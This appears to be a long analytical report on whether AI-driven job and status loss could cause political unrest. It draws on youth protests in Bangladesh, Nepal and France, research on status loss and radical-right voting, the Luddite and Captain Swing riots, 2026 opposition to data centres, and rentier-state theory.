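Protests over the same quotas in 2018 ended with a concession and no change of government. In 2024 the government had also conceded by late July, but its forces had already killed many people. Blocked careers explain why students were organised and in the streets, but the killings seem to explain why the rest of the country joined them. Inflation near 10 percent probably contributed, as did the lack of a peaceful way to remove Hasina, who had won an election in January that the main opposition party boycotted.

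### Protests in 2025 and 2026

Young people led large protests in several other countries over the next two years, but a lack of good jobs was seldom the main complaint. Nepal's protests were the most similar to Bangladesh's. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms while young Nepalis were sharing videos of the luxurious lives of politicians' children, whom they called "nepo kids". Police killed 19 people on the first day of protest. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. About a fifth of young Nepalis were unemployed and hundreds of thousands of people left each year to work abroad, so lack of opportunity was part of the background. Its role is hard to separate from that of corruption, because young people who see good positions go to politicians' relatives will blame corruption for not having one themselves.

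In Morocco, protests spread later that month after eight women died in a public hospital in Agadir. The protesters mainly wanted better hospitals and schools, and asked why the state was building stadiums for the 2030 World Cup instead. They also demanded jobs, at a time when more than a third of Moroccans aged 15 to 24 who wanted work had none. The government promised to spend more on health and education, and stayed in power.

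Protests over water and power cuts also began in Madagascar in September 2025. The UN human rights office reported at least 22 deaths in the first days. In October an elite army unit joined the protesters, the president fled, and a colonel took power. Few young people in Madagascar reach university, so a surplus of graduates had little to do with the outcome, which depended far more on the soldiers.

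French high school students began blocking their schools in September 2026, and universities joined them on 1 October. Blick's *Les facs rejoignent la fronde des lycéens français* (2026) reports that the students wanted replacements for absent teachers and more resources. By early November, police had detained almost 5,000 people (Público, *Los estudiantes franceses vuelven a bloquear centros educativos y convocan nuevas movilizaciones*). The school protests had also fed a wider movement against high prices and poor public services (Euronews, *Students block high schools across France ahead of general strike*, 2026), but none of these demands concerned jobs or AI.

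In *Mobilisation lycéenne*, the sociologist François Dubet (2026) sees fear about careers behind the student protests, and points out that students also protested at schools with fairly good conditions. In France the number of degrees has grown much faster than the number of skilled jobs, so young people must study longer than their parents did to reach the same position, and most fear that they will fall below it. This explanation is plausible, but it is Dubet's interpretation of the students' mood and was not among their demands.

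### What AI has done to young workers so far

The best-known evidence on young workers and AI comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

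This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks for them, and held up or grew where people use it more as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that schools and textbooks can pass on, and worse at knowledge that comes from experience. If they are right, AI reduces the value of the kind of knowledge that new graduates mainly have to offer.

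The cause of the gap remains uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and that other critics blamed remote work or excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. Education is a more serious problem for the view that AI is responsible. In a related comparison, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves that difference and makes it only marginally significant. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI does the kind of work that graduates do. The gap is also smaller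 in national surveys.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, wrote that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people use Claude to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

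McCrory and Brynjolfsson's team disagree less than this suggests. Both find no general loss of jobs, and McCrory also reports weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Unemployment figures can easily miss such a change because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. An Anthropic study in March 2026 therefore looked at new hires. It found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. It found no fall among older workers.

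So far most of those affected seem to have found other work. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll data was only about 2 percent lower than in 2022, because other occupations hired more of them. Some may be earning less than their education would once have brought them, a condition Campante and Chor connect with protest, but the payroll study does not follow individuals from their degrees to their jobs. A hiring slowdown is also not a single decision that people can protest against, unlike the court ruling in Bangladesh, and applicants who get no reply seldom know whether AI was the reason.

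Computer science enrolment at American universities grew quickly for years but has now started to fall. The shortage of entry-level programming jobs is a likely reason. As smaller classes graduate, fewer people should be left without the programming jobs they trained for. But avoiding computer science helps students only while other subjects offer better prospects, and the shift came too late for those who had already graduated.

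### When nobody expects a career

The mechanism applies well to the AI transition. A rich country would have millions of graduates who expected to use their degrees and had much less to lose by spending a day at a demonstration. They would probably turn to elections first, if they still believed elections could change anything. The protests in Bangladesh and Nepal suggest that the danger would grow quickly if the government shot protesters.

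In the later state, people would give up even less by protesting, because those on transfers would lose no income by marching unless the state took payments away from those who did. They could also use in politics all the skills that employers no longer wanted. This part of Campante and Chor's argument implies that a transfer economy should have more protest than any society before it.

However, the grievance would weaken. Campante and Chor found the strongest link between education and protest among people who earned less than their schooling predicted. If everyone received the same payment, nobody could fall short in this way. If no one had been a salaried historian for thirty years, a person who studied history for pleasure would have no reason to feel cheated of a career. Fewer people might also study for long, and those who studied less would have less practice at organising.

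This change would take a generation. If the last students to expect ordinary careers graduated at 22 in 2030, they would turn 40 in 2048. Until then, many of them would be in the age group that grew in every Arab country that had a major uprising, and they would live alongside younger people who had never expected to work.

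## Status loss and downward mobility

A bank clerk who used to decide on loans but now only explains a computer's decisions to customers has lost status, even if his salary is the same. Unlike a graduate who never finds the job she trained for, he is defending something he once had, and a larger salary would not necessarily restore it. Research on people like him comes mostly from rich democracies and mostly concerns how they vote. It suggests that losing status turns people against the established parties, even if they have not become poorer.

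### Losing what one had

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr described *relative deprivation* as a gap between what people think they deserve and what they think they can get, which they can feel however much they have. The gap can open when expectations rise while conditions stay the same, as when a country educates more people than it can employ in good jobs. It can also open when conditions get worse while expectations stay the same, as happened to the clerk. Gurr thought people would be angrier about losing what they had than about losing hope of something they had never had.

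In 1962 the sociologist James Davies described a J-curve of rising expectations, in which a long improvement is followed by a sharp reversal. If incomes grow by 3 percent a year for twenty years and then drop by 15 percent within two, people are still about 54 percent richer than at the start, but they have 20 percent less than if growth had continued. Davies thought that people judge their situation by the second comparison. He illustrated the idea with the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

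The curve explains why people become angry better than it predicts what they will do. Cases chosen because a revolution occurred cannot show how often a reversal leads to one. In the United States, the Great Depression followed years of growth and led to Franklin Roosevelt's landslide in 1932, but not to a revolution.

People might defend a position more fiercely than they would pursue a new one for several reasons. In psychological experiments, people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. People also tend to see the existing social ranking as justified, as Ciccolini points out in *Who Is Left Behind?*, so a change in it looks unfair to those who move down. And people with a position to lose usually have some money, skills and contacts to defend it with, as did many of the craftsmen who attacked machines in the nineteenth century.

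People just above the bottom of the social hierarchy may fear falling the most, because they have little status but still enough to worry about losing it. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, cite research on "last place aversion", an especially strong dislike of being at the bottom of a ranking.

### Keeping the job but losing the standing

Gidron and Hall studied *subjective social status*, the respect people believe they get from society. An international survey measured it by asking people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder. In 15 European countries in 2009, people lower on the ladder were more likely to have voted for the radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism and hostility to immigration with attacks on elites as corrupt. Among people with the same occupation, education and income, the predicted probability of having voted for these parties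 was about 6 percent for a person of medium-high status and 11 percent for a person of medium-low status.

Gidron and Hall also compared surveys from 12 rich democracies between about 1990 and 2014. In all but two of the countries, men without a college education had lost status relative to the rest of the population. Women had gained status relative to men in nine of the countries. Gidron and Hall attribute the men's decline to the loss of decent low-skilled jobs and to a shift in what society admires, from the hard work these men once took pride in to skill and enterprise.

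Each survey sampled different people, so the data cannot show that a man who lost status then changed his vote. The effect could also run the other way, if radical right politicians convince their supporters that society looks down on them.

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study routine workers, such as machine operators and office clerks, whose tasks are easy to automate. These workers make up 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies. Their numbers have fallen sharply, mostly because fewer people enter these occupations and more retire from them. Many of these workers keep their jobs until they retire, while other people's positions improve.

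Kurer found that a sense of relative decline, rather than unemployment or hardship, led routine workers to support right-wing populist parties. Workers who lost their jobs tended to make economic demands instead. He concludes that ordinary welfare policy may do little to win back those who feel they are in decline. If Kurer is right, a generous allowance would not restore a bank clerk's loyalty to the established parties, because he misses his old place in society.

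Studies of automation have similar findings. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found more support for the radical right among western Europeans who were more vulnerable to industrial robots. They estimated each person's vulnerability from the jobs that similar people had held before robots spread, because workers whom robots had already replaced no longer held the vulnerable jobs. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* notes that this research has concentrated on workers with low or medium skills. Highly educated people seemed to gain from new technology and tended to support mainstream parties, so we can infer little from the robot studies about what lawyers or programmers would do if AI took over their work.

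Ciccolini measured lost standing without asking people how they felt. He divided the population into 15 occupational classes and gave each class a score for its economic position:

position = ln [(class income ÷ income of the poor) ÷ (income of the rich ÷ class income)]

Here "the poor" are people at the 10th percentile of income and "the rich" are people at the 90th. The score is zero if the class is proportionally as far from the poor as from the rich, and it falls if the class moves closer to the poor than to the rich. The score does not change if all incomes grow at the same rate.

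Between 2003 and 2019, the incomes of low-skilled service workers in Sweden grew by 18 percent, while those of the poor grew by 15 percent and those of the rich by 35 percent. The service workers' position relative to the poor and the rich therefore fell by 0.12, even though their incomes rose. That fall is roughly one standard deviation of the five-year changes in position that Ciccolini compared with votes in 23 elections in 11 European countries. About 14 percent of a class's voters chose the radical right when its change in position was that far below the average, compared with 11 percent when it was that far above.

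These figures control for changes in absolute income, so they are good evidence that position matters separately from living standards. The effect is modest, a little less than half that of education, and appears to be absent among people with a university degree.

### Falling below one's parents

People may also judge their position against their parents'. A doctor's daughter who becomes a receptionist has fallen by this standard, even though she never held a higher post. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) measured such disappointments with a long-running survey of German households. They used machine learning to predict each person's occupational status from the father's job and education and from the person's childhood circumstances, such as school grades. They then subtracted the status the person had actually reached.

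The predictions do not directly measure what people hoped for, but the survey had recorded the career aspirations of a small group of young people at age 17. Disappointment measured against these aspirations was closely related to disappointment measured against the predictions.

In a sample of about 5,900 Germans, people who had fallen further below their predicted status were more likely to abstain or vote for a radical party in the 2017 election than others with similar current incomes and education. A shortfall of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of 1 to 2 percentage points in the probability of abstaining, a similar rise for voting radical, and a fall of about 3 points for voting mainstream. About 14 percent of the sample voted for a radical party, so the effect is noticeable but not dramatic.

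The link with radical voting was much weaker among women, perhaps because their opportunities had improved over the same decades, or because a father's job is a poor guide to what a daughter expects. Disappointed children of low-skilled workers tended to support the radical right. Those whose fathers had high-status jobs leaned towards the radical left, although this result is uncertain.

Later research confirms the link between downward mobility and far-right support. Jacobs and Kayser (2025), in *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, found that the link remained after they controlled for people's starting status, and that decline mattered more than mobility in general. Derndorfer (2025), studying 13 western European countries, found more support for the radical right among people in occupations with a high risk of downward mobility.

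*Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support in Western Europe* (Gugushvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, 2025) found that downward mobility was clearly linked to voting for the radical right only when the fall was long. The study used surveys from 12 countries between 2002 and 2010 and divided people into a top class of managers and professionals, an intermediate class and a working class. The children of managers and professionals who ended up in the working class had 1.55 to 1.75 times the odds of voting for the radical right that their parents' class and their own class alone would predict. Shorter falls had no statistically significant effect.

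Long falls were also rare, experienced by only 2.9 percent of the sample. Of these people, 6.9 percent voted for the radical right, which is about two in every thousand people in the whole sample. Downward mobility can therefore affect those who experience it and still explain very little of the radical right's success.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025) similarly argues that economic insecurity accounts for only a modest share of the populist vote. A German study, *Modernization Losers’ Revenge?*, found little sign in 2016 that people with lower incomes identified more with the country's main radical-right party. That result is stronger evidence against poverty as an explanation than against status loss, because many people with low incomes have always had low incomes.

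AI could make steep downward mobility common. If it replaced most managers and professionals within a decade, far more than 2.9 percent of people would have dropped from the top class. How they would vote is uncertain, since Ciccolini found no effect among graduates, and in Germany the disappointed graduates did not turn to the radical right.

### Who goes out to protest?

Kurer, Häusermann, Wüest and Enggist (2019) separated two kinds of economic grievance and found that they had opposite effects on protest. People with a long-term disadvantage, such as lasting poverty, were less politically active than others, while people whose prospects were getting worse were more active. Studies that combine the two groups can easily find no effect.

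In voting, too, people who still have something to lose are more likely to act than those with the least. According to *Dualization and electoral realignment*, people in unstable service jobs mostly abstain, while industrial workers with relatively secure jobs support the populist right because they fear relative decline.

There is unusually good data on Chile's 2019 protests. Metro fares in Santiago rose on 6 October, students responded by evading them, and by 25 October about 1.2 million people were demonstrating in the city. The unrest left 36 people dead and more than 11,500 injured. Income inequality had been falling for almost two decades, though the richest had increased their share of the country's wealth.

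A survey had interviewed the same Chileans before and after the protests began. Bargain, Jara and Rivera, in *Social gaps, perceived inequality and protests*, used it to study 2,277 people of working age. For each person they calculated

social gap = actual rank − perceived rank

with actual rank based on income, occupation or a combination of these with education. Someone in the eighth tenth of the income distribution who puts herself on the fourth of ten rungs has a gap of four. Most people place themselves near the middle of society, so large gaps are most common among those who are fairly well off.

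About 29 percent of the people in the main analysis had protested in 2019. People whose gap was one standard deviation larger in 2018 were 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to protest. The gap had also been widening before 2019 among people who went on to protest. It was less strongly related to justifying violence, and sometimes not related at all, so it seems to explain participation in protests better than approval of violence such as burning metro stations.

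Bargain and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gap causes protest. The gap is also hard to separate from the ranks used to calculate it, and when they also controlled for occupation, the occupation-based gap no longer predicted protest. A large gap does not prove that anyone has lost status either, since a teacher, for example, may always have felt poorer than she was. The study does show that the protesters were mainly from the middle and upper middle classes, which fits the European evidence that the poorest are seldom the most active.

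### When a changed vote changes the political order

In rich democracies, people who lose standing usually change their vote or stop voting, and very few attack the state. Even in Chile, the protests led to elections and two draft constitutions, both of which voters rejected. But the average vote share of right-wing populist parties in Europe grew from less than 2 percent in 1980 to more than 12 percent in 2016, according to Gidron and Hall. Such parties can change which coalitions are possible and what other parties promise, even where they never govern.

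A small effect can also decide a close vote. In 2016, 52 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that an economic effect of 4 percentage points does little to explain that result, which is true as an account of what Leave voters wanted. But if an effect of that size had applied across the whole country, Leave would have received 48 percent without it and lost. Status loss may have added only a little to the Leave vote, but that could have been enough to change the country's constitutional position.

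The greater danger is that the winners will use their power to make themselves hard to remove. In Hungary, a party that won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 used that majority to rewrite the constitution and the electoral law. Germany in 1933 is the extreme case. The Nazis became the largest party through elections and then abolished competitive elections. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, whom Ciccolini cites, blamed fascism on middle classes squeezed between big industry and an increasingly powerful working class. His explanation is incomplete, since later research found Nazi voters in every class. But the case shows that discontented voters can help end a democracy without fighting.

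Status loss can supply the votes for an electoral upheaval, but whether the upheaval goes this far depends largely on courts, parties and officials, and on how large a majority the electoral system gives the winner.

### If nearly everyone falls

If a chatbot takes over a call-centre worker's job, she may have to take other office work for less pay. A single small drop in status might not change her vote, since such drops had no clear effect in Gugushvili and colleagues' study. But AI could take over her new job too, and several small drops can add up to a large one.

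There is some evidence that a fall in status hurts less when it is shared, as it would be if most occupations fell together. Gugushvili and colleagues found that the effect of downward mobility depended on how much mobility there was in the country as a whole. *The link between downward class mobility and far-right support* reports that the effect is stronger when the decline is not typical of a person's class. A lawyer who loses her practice has less reason to feel ashamed or wonder what she did wrong if all her friends have lost theirs too.

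A shared loss may have more political effect than an individual one. Ciccolini cites research showing that people tend to blame themselves for a misfortune that happens only to them, but blame the system when it happens to their whole group. His results fit this idea when compared with those from the German study. Disappointed individuals in Germany were more likely to abstain, whereas people in the declining classes Ciccolini studied were as likely to vote as anyone else and more likely to choose the radical right. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hint. Still, a loss of status shared by nearly everyone could be easier to bear and also easier to organise around.

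Much depends on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose that the 10th percentile of income is $15,000, the 90th is $90,000, and the owners of AI companies, who are far fewer than a tenth of the population, receive $400,000 each. AI then takes over all the work. Each owner's income rises to $5 million, and the state pays everyone else $50,000. The table shows the results of Ciccolini's formula for this case, first with the 90th percentile as "the rich" and then with the owners.

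| Person | Income before | Income after | Change in position, compared with the 90th percentile | Change in position, compared with the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | $20,000 | $50,000 | +1.2 | −1.9 |
| Office worker | $40,000 | $50,000 | −0.2 | −3.3 |
| Lawyer | $100,000 | $50,000 | −2.0 | −5.1 |

By the usual measure, the cleaner rises and the lawyer falls to the same level, while the office worker falls slightly despite becoming richer. This measure leaves out the owners, because the person at the 90th percentile is now an ordinary recipient. If people compare themselves with the owners, everyone else has fallen, even the cleaner, whose income has more than doubled. These changes are many times larger than any Ciccolini observed, so his results cannot predict how such people would vote. But the same payment could create winners and losers among ordinary people or make nearly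 everyone a loser, depending on whom they compare themselves with.

Chile offers some evidence that resentment of a remote elite can contribute to protest even while most incomes are becoming more equal. Both the social gap and anger about inequality predicted protest there. Many middle-class Chileans felt that anyone outside the elite was condemned to insecurity. But they also accused the rich of evading taxes and politicians of corruption. After an AI transition, owners who visibly paid for everyone's allowance might therefore provoke less anger, at least as long as they kept paying.

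Both comparisons would probably matter during the transition. People whose occupations had not yet fallen would be much like Kurer's routine workers, except that they could make up most of the workforce. Because their grievance would not depend on low pay, status loss is likely to remain a cause of electoral upheaval as long as governments hold fair elections.

The effect of status loss should weaken over time. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that people born into a society with poor prospects will adjust their expectations, and that the present disruption may therefore be temporary. Because people measure themselves against their parents, the adjustment could take a generation longer than the loss of work. A girl who was 14 when AI ended her mother's medical career might feel the loss of status all her life, though she had never held a job. Her own children would be less likely to feel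 it, because their mother would have lived on the same payment as everyone else.

By then, most people would be more like the long-term poor than like workers whose prospects are getting worse. If the finding about long-standing disadvantage still held, they would be less likely to protest. That would not show that they were content, since disadvantaged people today often stay out of politics because they lack money, education and connections. But people on transfers would have more free time than the poor have now, and perhaps as much education as they wanted. A sudden cut in the transfers could also impose a new loss on people whose disadvantage had been stable.

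## Revolts against labour-saving machines

People who lose standing in a modern democracy usually express their anger by voting. Most English workers of the early nineteenth century could not vote, and some of them broke the machines that replaced them. These revolts are the closest precedent for an uprising against AI.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and northern England who attacked machinery between 1811 and 1816. Many had a skilled trade, such as knitting stockings on a frame or finishing woollen cloth. They wanted employers to pay the customary rates, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop making shoddy goods that drove down prices. The Luddites did not object to all machines, and the knitters had used frames for generations.

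Trade unions were illegal, so the workers had few lawful ways to press these demands. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), a study of AI and political violence, reports that they destroyed nearly 1,000 frames in the first three months. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

### Threshing machines and winter work

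Farm labourers revolted on a larger scale in 1830. The Captain Swing riots, named after the signature on threatening letters to farmers, began in Kent that August. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested how much threshing machines contributed to the unrest.

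Labourers threshed grain by hand, using a flail to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could operate it. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, but summer unemployment was no different.

Nobody counted the machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines that appeared in county surveys of agriculture, and took the riots from a database of court records and newspaper reports. Their study covered 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without.

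This gap could understate the machines' effect if farmers who feared a riot avoided buying them, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, much as Bai and Jia used small rivers in China. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines but were similar to others in population density, types of work, spending on poor relief and earlier unrest.

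A parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the riots by the machines gives roughly 6.5 extra riots per recorded machine. This figure is probably too high because the records missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement for one. If the records missed eight in nine machines everywhere, each real machine would account for less than one extra riot.

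Even then the estimate looks too high. Applied to all the roughly 600 recorded machines, it would imply about 3,900 riots, more than took place. Its margin of error runs from about 3 to 10 riots per machine. The study is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but its estimate of how much is unreliable.

The machines also explain the location of the riots better than their timing. Farmers had been buying them in growing numbers since about 1810, but the riots came in 1830, when there was also bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Riots also spread from parish to parish.

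The link between machines and riots seems to have been much weaker where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link was only a third as strong as in the farther half, perhaps because labourers who lost their winter work could move to a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, on which families had often kept a cow or some sheep. These comparisons are more tentative, because the soil method did not work well in the smaller groups of parishes and because parishes near towns differed from remote ones in other ways.

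### Poor relief, repression and reform

The labourers rioted even though England already had a form of welfare. Parishes had to support their poor, and under the Speenhamland system of 1795 many parishes topped up low wages. According to the Peel Web, a history site, this encouraged farmers to pay less. Parishes then cut relief, and attempts to cut it further were one cause of the riots. The local ratepayers who decided on relief were often the farmers who employed the labourers, so a farmer could buy a threshing machine and also reduce relief for the men it replaced.

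Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest was bound to follow without a robust welfare system to support the displaced workers. That is plausible, but his study with Caprettini cannot confirm it, since they lacked the data to control for discontent with poor relief. Official commissioners took nearly the opposite view in 1833, blaming low wages and the demoralising effect of Speenhamland poor relief. *The Swing Riots of 1830* advises some scepticism about the commissioners' report because its writers wanted to change the law. The riots do show that relief at the level of the 1820s was not enough to keep the peace.

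The army ended the unrest, and judges passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

The rioters may nevertheless have delayed the machines. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas where riots had occurred. By frightening the government, the riots also helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more property owners the vote but left out the labourers. Two years later a new Poor Law replaced wage top-ups with workhouses, which held about 200,000 people by 1841. According to the reference article *Captain Swing*, the riots probably contributed to this law indirectly.

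### What opponents of AI are objecting to

The largest organised opposition to AI so far has been to the data centres that run it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion data centre for Meta. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres.

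Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. An organiser who canvassed in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Others complained of air pollution and the use of scarce water. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an activist who said rural voters resented such giveaways while their schools were closing.

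Jobs were a lesser theme. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns, alongside energy bills and land use. But losing jobs can also make a town want a data centre. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) describes a rural community in Georgia that sought one after losing its biggest employer and 70 percent of its tax base. The November votes are therefore weak evidence of a revolt by displaced workers, although they are strong evidence that people dislike having data centres nearby.

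Complaints about work are more prominent online. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, found that calls to destroy data centres before the centres destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in hostile discussions. Posting such a message takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what the writer would do.

Workers have organised against AI mainly where they already had a union. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023. Their contract stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Video game performers ended a strike of almost a year in 2025 with a contract that requires their consent before a company makes a digital copy of them. Both groups were defending jobs they still had against employers who still needed them. The hunger strikers who camped outside AI companies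 in 2025 instead wanted a halt to the development of the most advanced systems.

A few opponents have turned to violence. The table lists the main attacks that Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) connects with AI or technology more broadly. The American cases had not yet come to trial when he wrote.

| Date | Target | Apparent or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data centre under construction in Meudon, France | Surveillance and the war in Gaza |
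| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin; 45,000 homes lost electricity | Fossil fuels and the power used by AI |
| 6 April 2026 | Home of a city councillor in Indianapolis | A planned data centre |
| 7 April 2026 | Research site in Pisa, Italy, and electrical facilities in central France | Links between technology and war |
| 10 April 2026 | Home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Fear that AI will end humanity |

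Lost jobs do not appear among these reasons. Lubrano found no coordinated campaign, only individuals and small cells who had begun to choose similar targets. Many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from violence after the spring attacks, according to The Soufan Center (2026). But in September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings.

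Veilleux-Lepage suggests that when someone loses a job or a welfare benefit because of an AI system, it is often hard to say who made the decision, so they may direct their anger at people and buildings that are easy to identify. This could explain why someone would shoot at a councillor's house. However, the suspects in the American cases are not known to have been harmed by an AI system's decision, so the idea remains untested. He also points out that hundreds of millions of people share these anxieties, while only a few are suspected of acting on them violently.

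### Why break a data centre?

The most practical motive for machine-breaking is to get one's work back. A labourer who broke the threshing machine on a nearby farm in November could hope to be threshing by hand in December. Attacks on AI can frighten executives or cut off a city's electricity, but they cannot restore the attacker's own job. If an accountant burned down a data centre, the software would run on computers somewhere else, and she would not get her clients back.

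Opponents have more power over data centres that have not been built yet. A new data centre needs land, electricity and permits, and a town can legally refuse them. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Restrictions on that scale could slow the spread of AI, though companies could build in other states or abroad. Companies could also weaken the opposition by paying for their own power stations and lowering their neighbours' bills. Workers worried about their jobs would then lose most of their present allies.

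Displaced office workers would also find it harder to gather. The labourers of one parish had lost the same work with the same few farmers, and densely populated parishes had more riots. A translator's or programmer's customers and colleagues may live in a dozen countries. Jedlička argues that highly skilled workers may be better at organising than earlier victims of technology. The screenwriters' case supports his view, but they had a strong union before AI became a threat, and most programmers don't have a union.

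The finding that other work reduced unrest has the most troubling implication for an AI transition. Young Americans whom employers no longer hire in occupations exposed to AI seem mostly to have found other jobs, as some farm labourers could by moving to a mill town. This may be one reason why there has been so little protest about jobs. If AI took over the other occupations too, the whole country would resemble the remote parishes, where the link between machines and riots was three times as strong. The resemblance would be closest if payments to displaced workers were as meagre as poor relief in 1830, and if the owners of the machines had as much say over those payments as they had over poor relief.

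In the later state, few people would have a job to win back, so this motive for revolt would largely disappear. Data centres would still use land and water, and people would presumably still object to living beside one. But if everyone's income came from AI profits, shutting down a data centre would reduce the protesters' own payments. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, a description that could fit almost everybody in a transfer economy.

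## Whether transferred income buys political quiet

People who lived on the profits of AI would have a reason to leave the data centres alone, but they might still turn against the government. History offers a partial test, because large groups have lived mainly on what the state gave them, including the citizens of the Gulf oil monarchies and the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan.

### Oil money for obedience

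A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from natural resources rather than taxes, and distributes part of it to citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described the type in 1970, with Iran as his main example. Later writers added the idea of a political bargain, in which the ruler provides jobs, housing, health care and cheap fuel while collecting little or no tax, and citizens give up a say in government in return. Oil money also pays for the police and lets the ruler hire people who might otherwise organise an opposition.

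Citizens of the richest of these states already live somewhat as people would in a transfer economy. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, much as AI would. But most Kuwaitis and Qataris who work have government jobs, which give them a rank and a place to go in the morning as well as an income, so an allowance without a job might buy less loyalty.

Several studies suggest that transferred income does buy political quiet. The political scientist Benjamin Smith compared 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999 and found that governments with more oil wealth lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, even after he accounted for repression. When oil prices collapsed, the states most dependent on oil had more protests, but their governments were no more likely to fall.

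Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because a country with weak institutions may become both authoritarian and dependent on oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth had made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross, a leading defender of the theory, replied that foreign companies took most of the profit until governments nationalised their oil in the 1970s. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

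The amount of money per person also seems to matter. Matthias Basedau and Jann Lay found in 2009 that countries with a very large oil income per person mostly avoided civil war, while dependence on oil could make conflict more likely where income per person from oil was lower. These opposite effects might explain why oil exports did not improve the forecasts of Goldstone and colleagues. Even a large income does not guarantee political quiet. A revolution overthrew the shah of Iran nine years after Mahdavy wrote about the country, and after a huge rise in its oil revenue.

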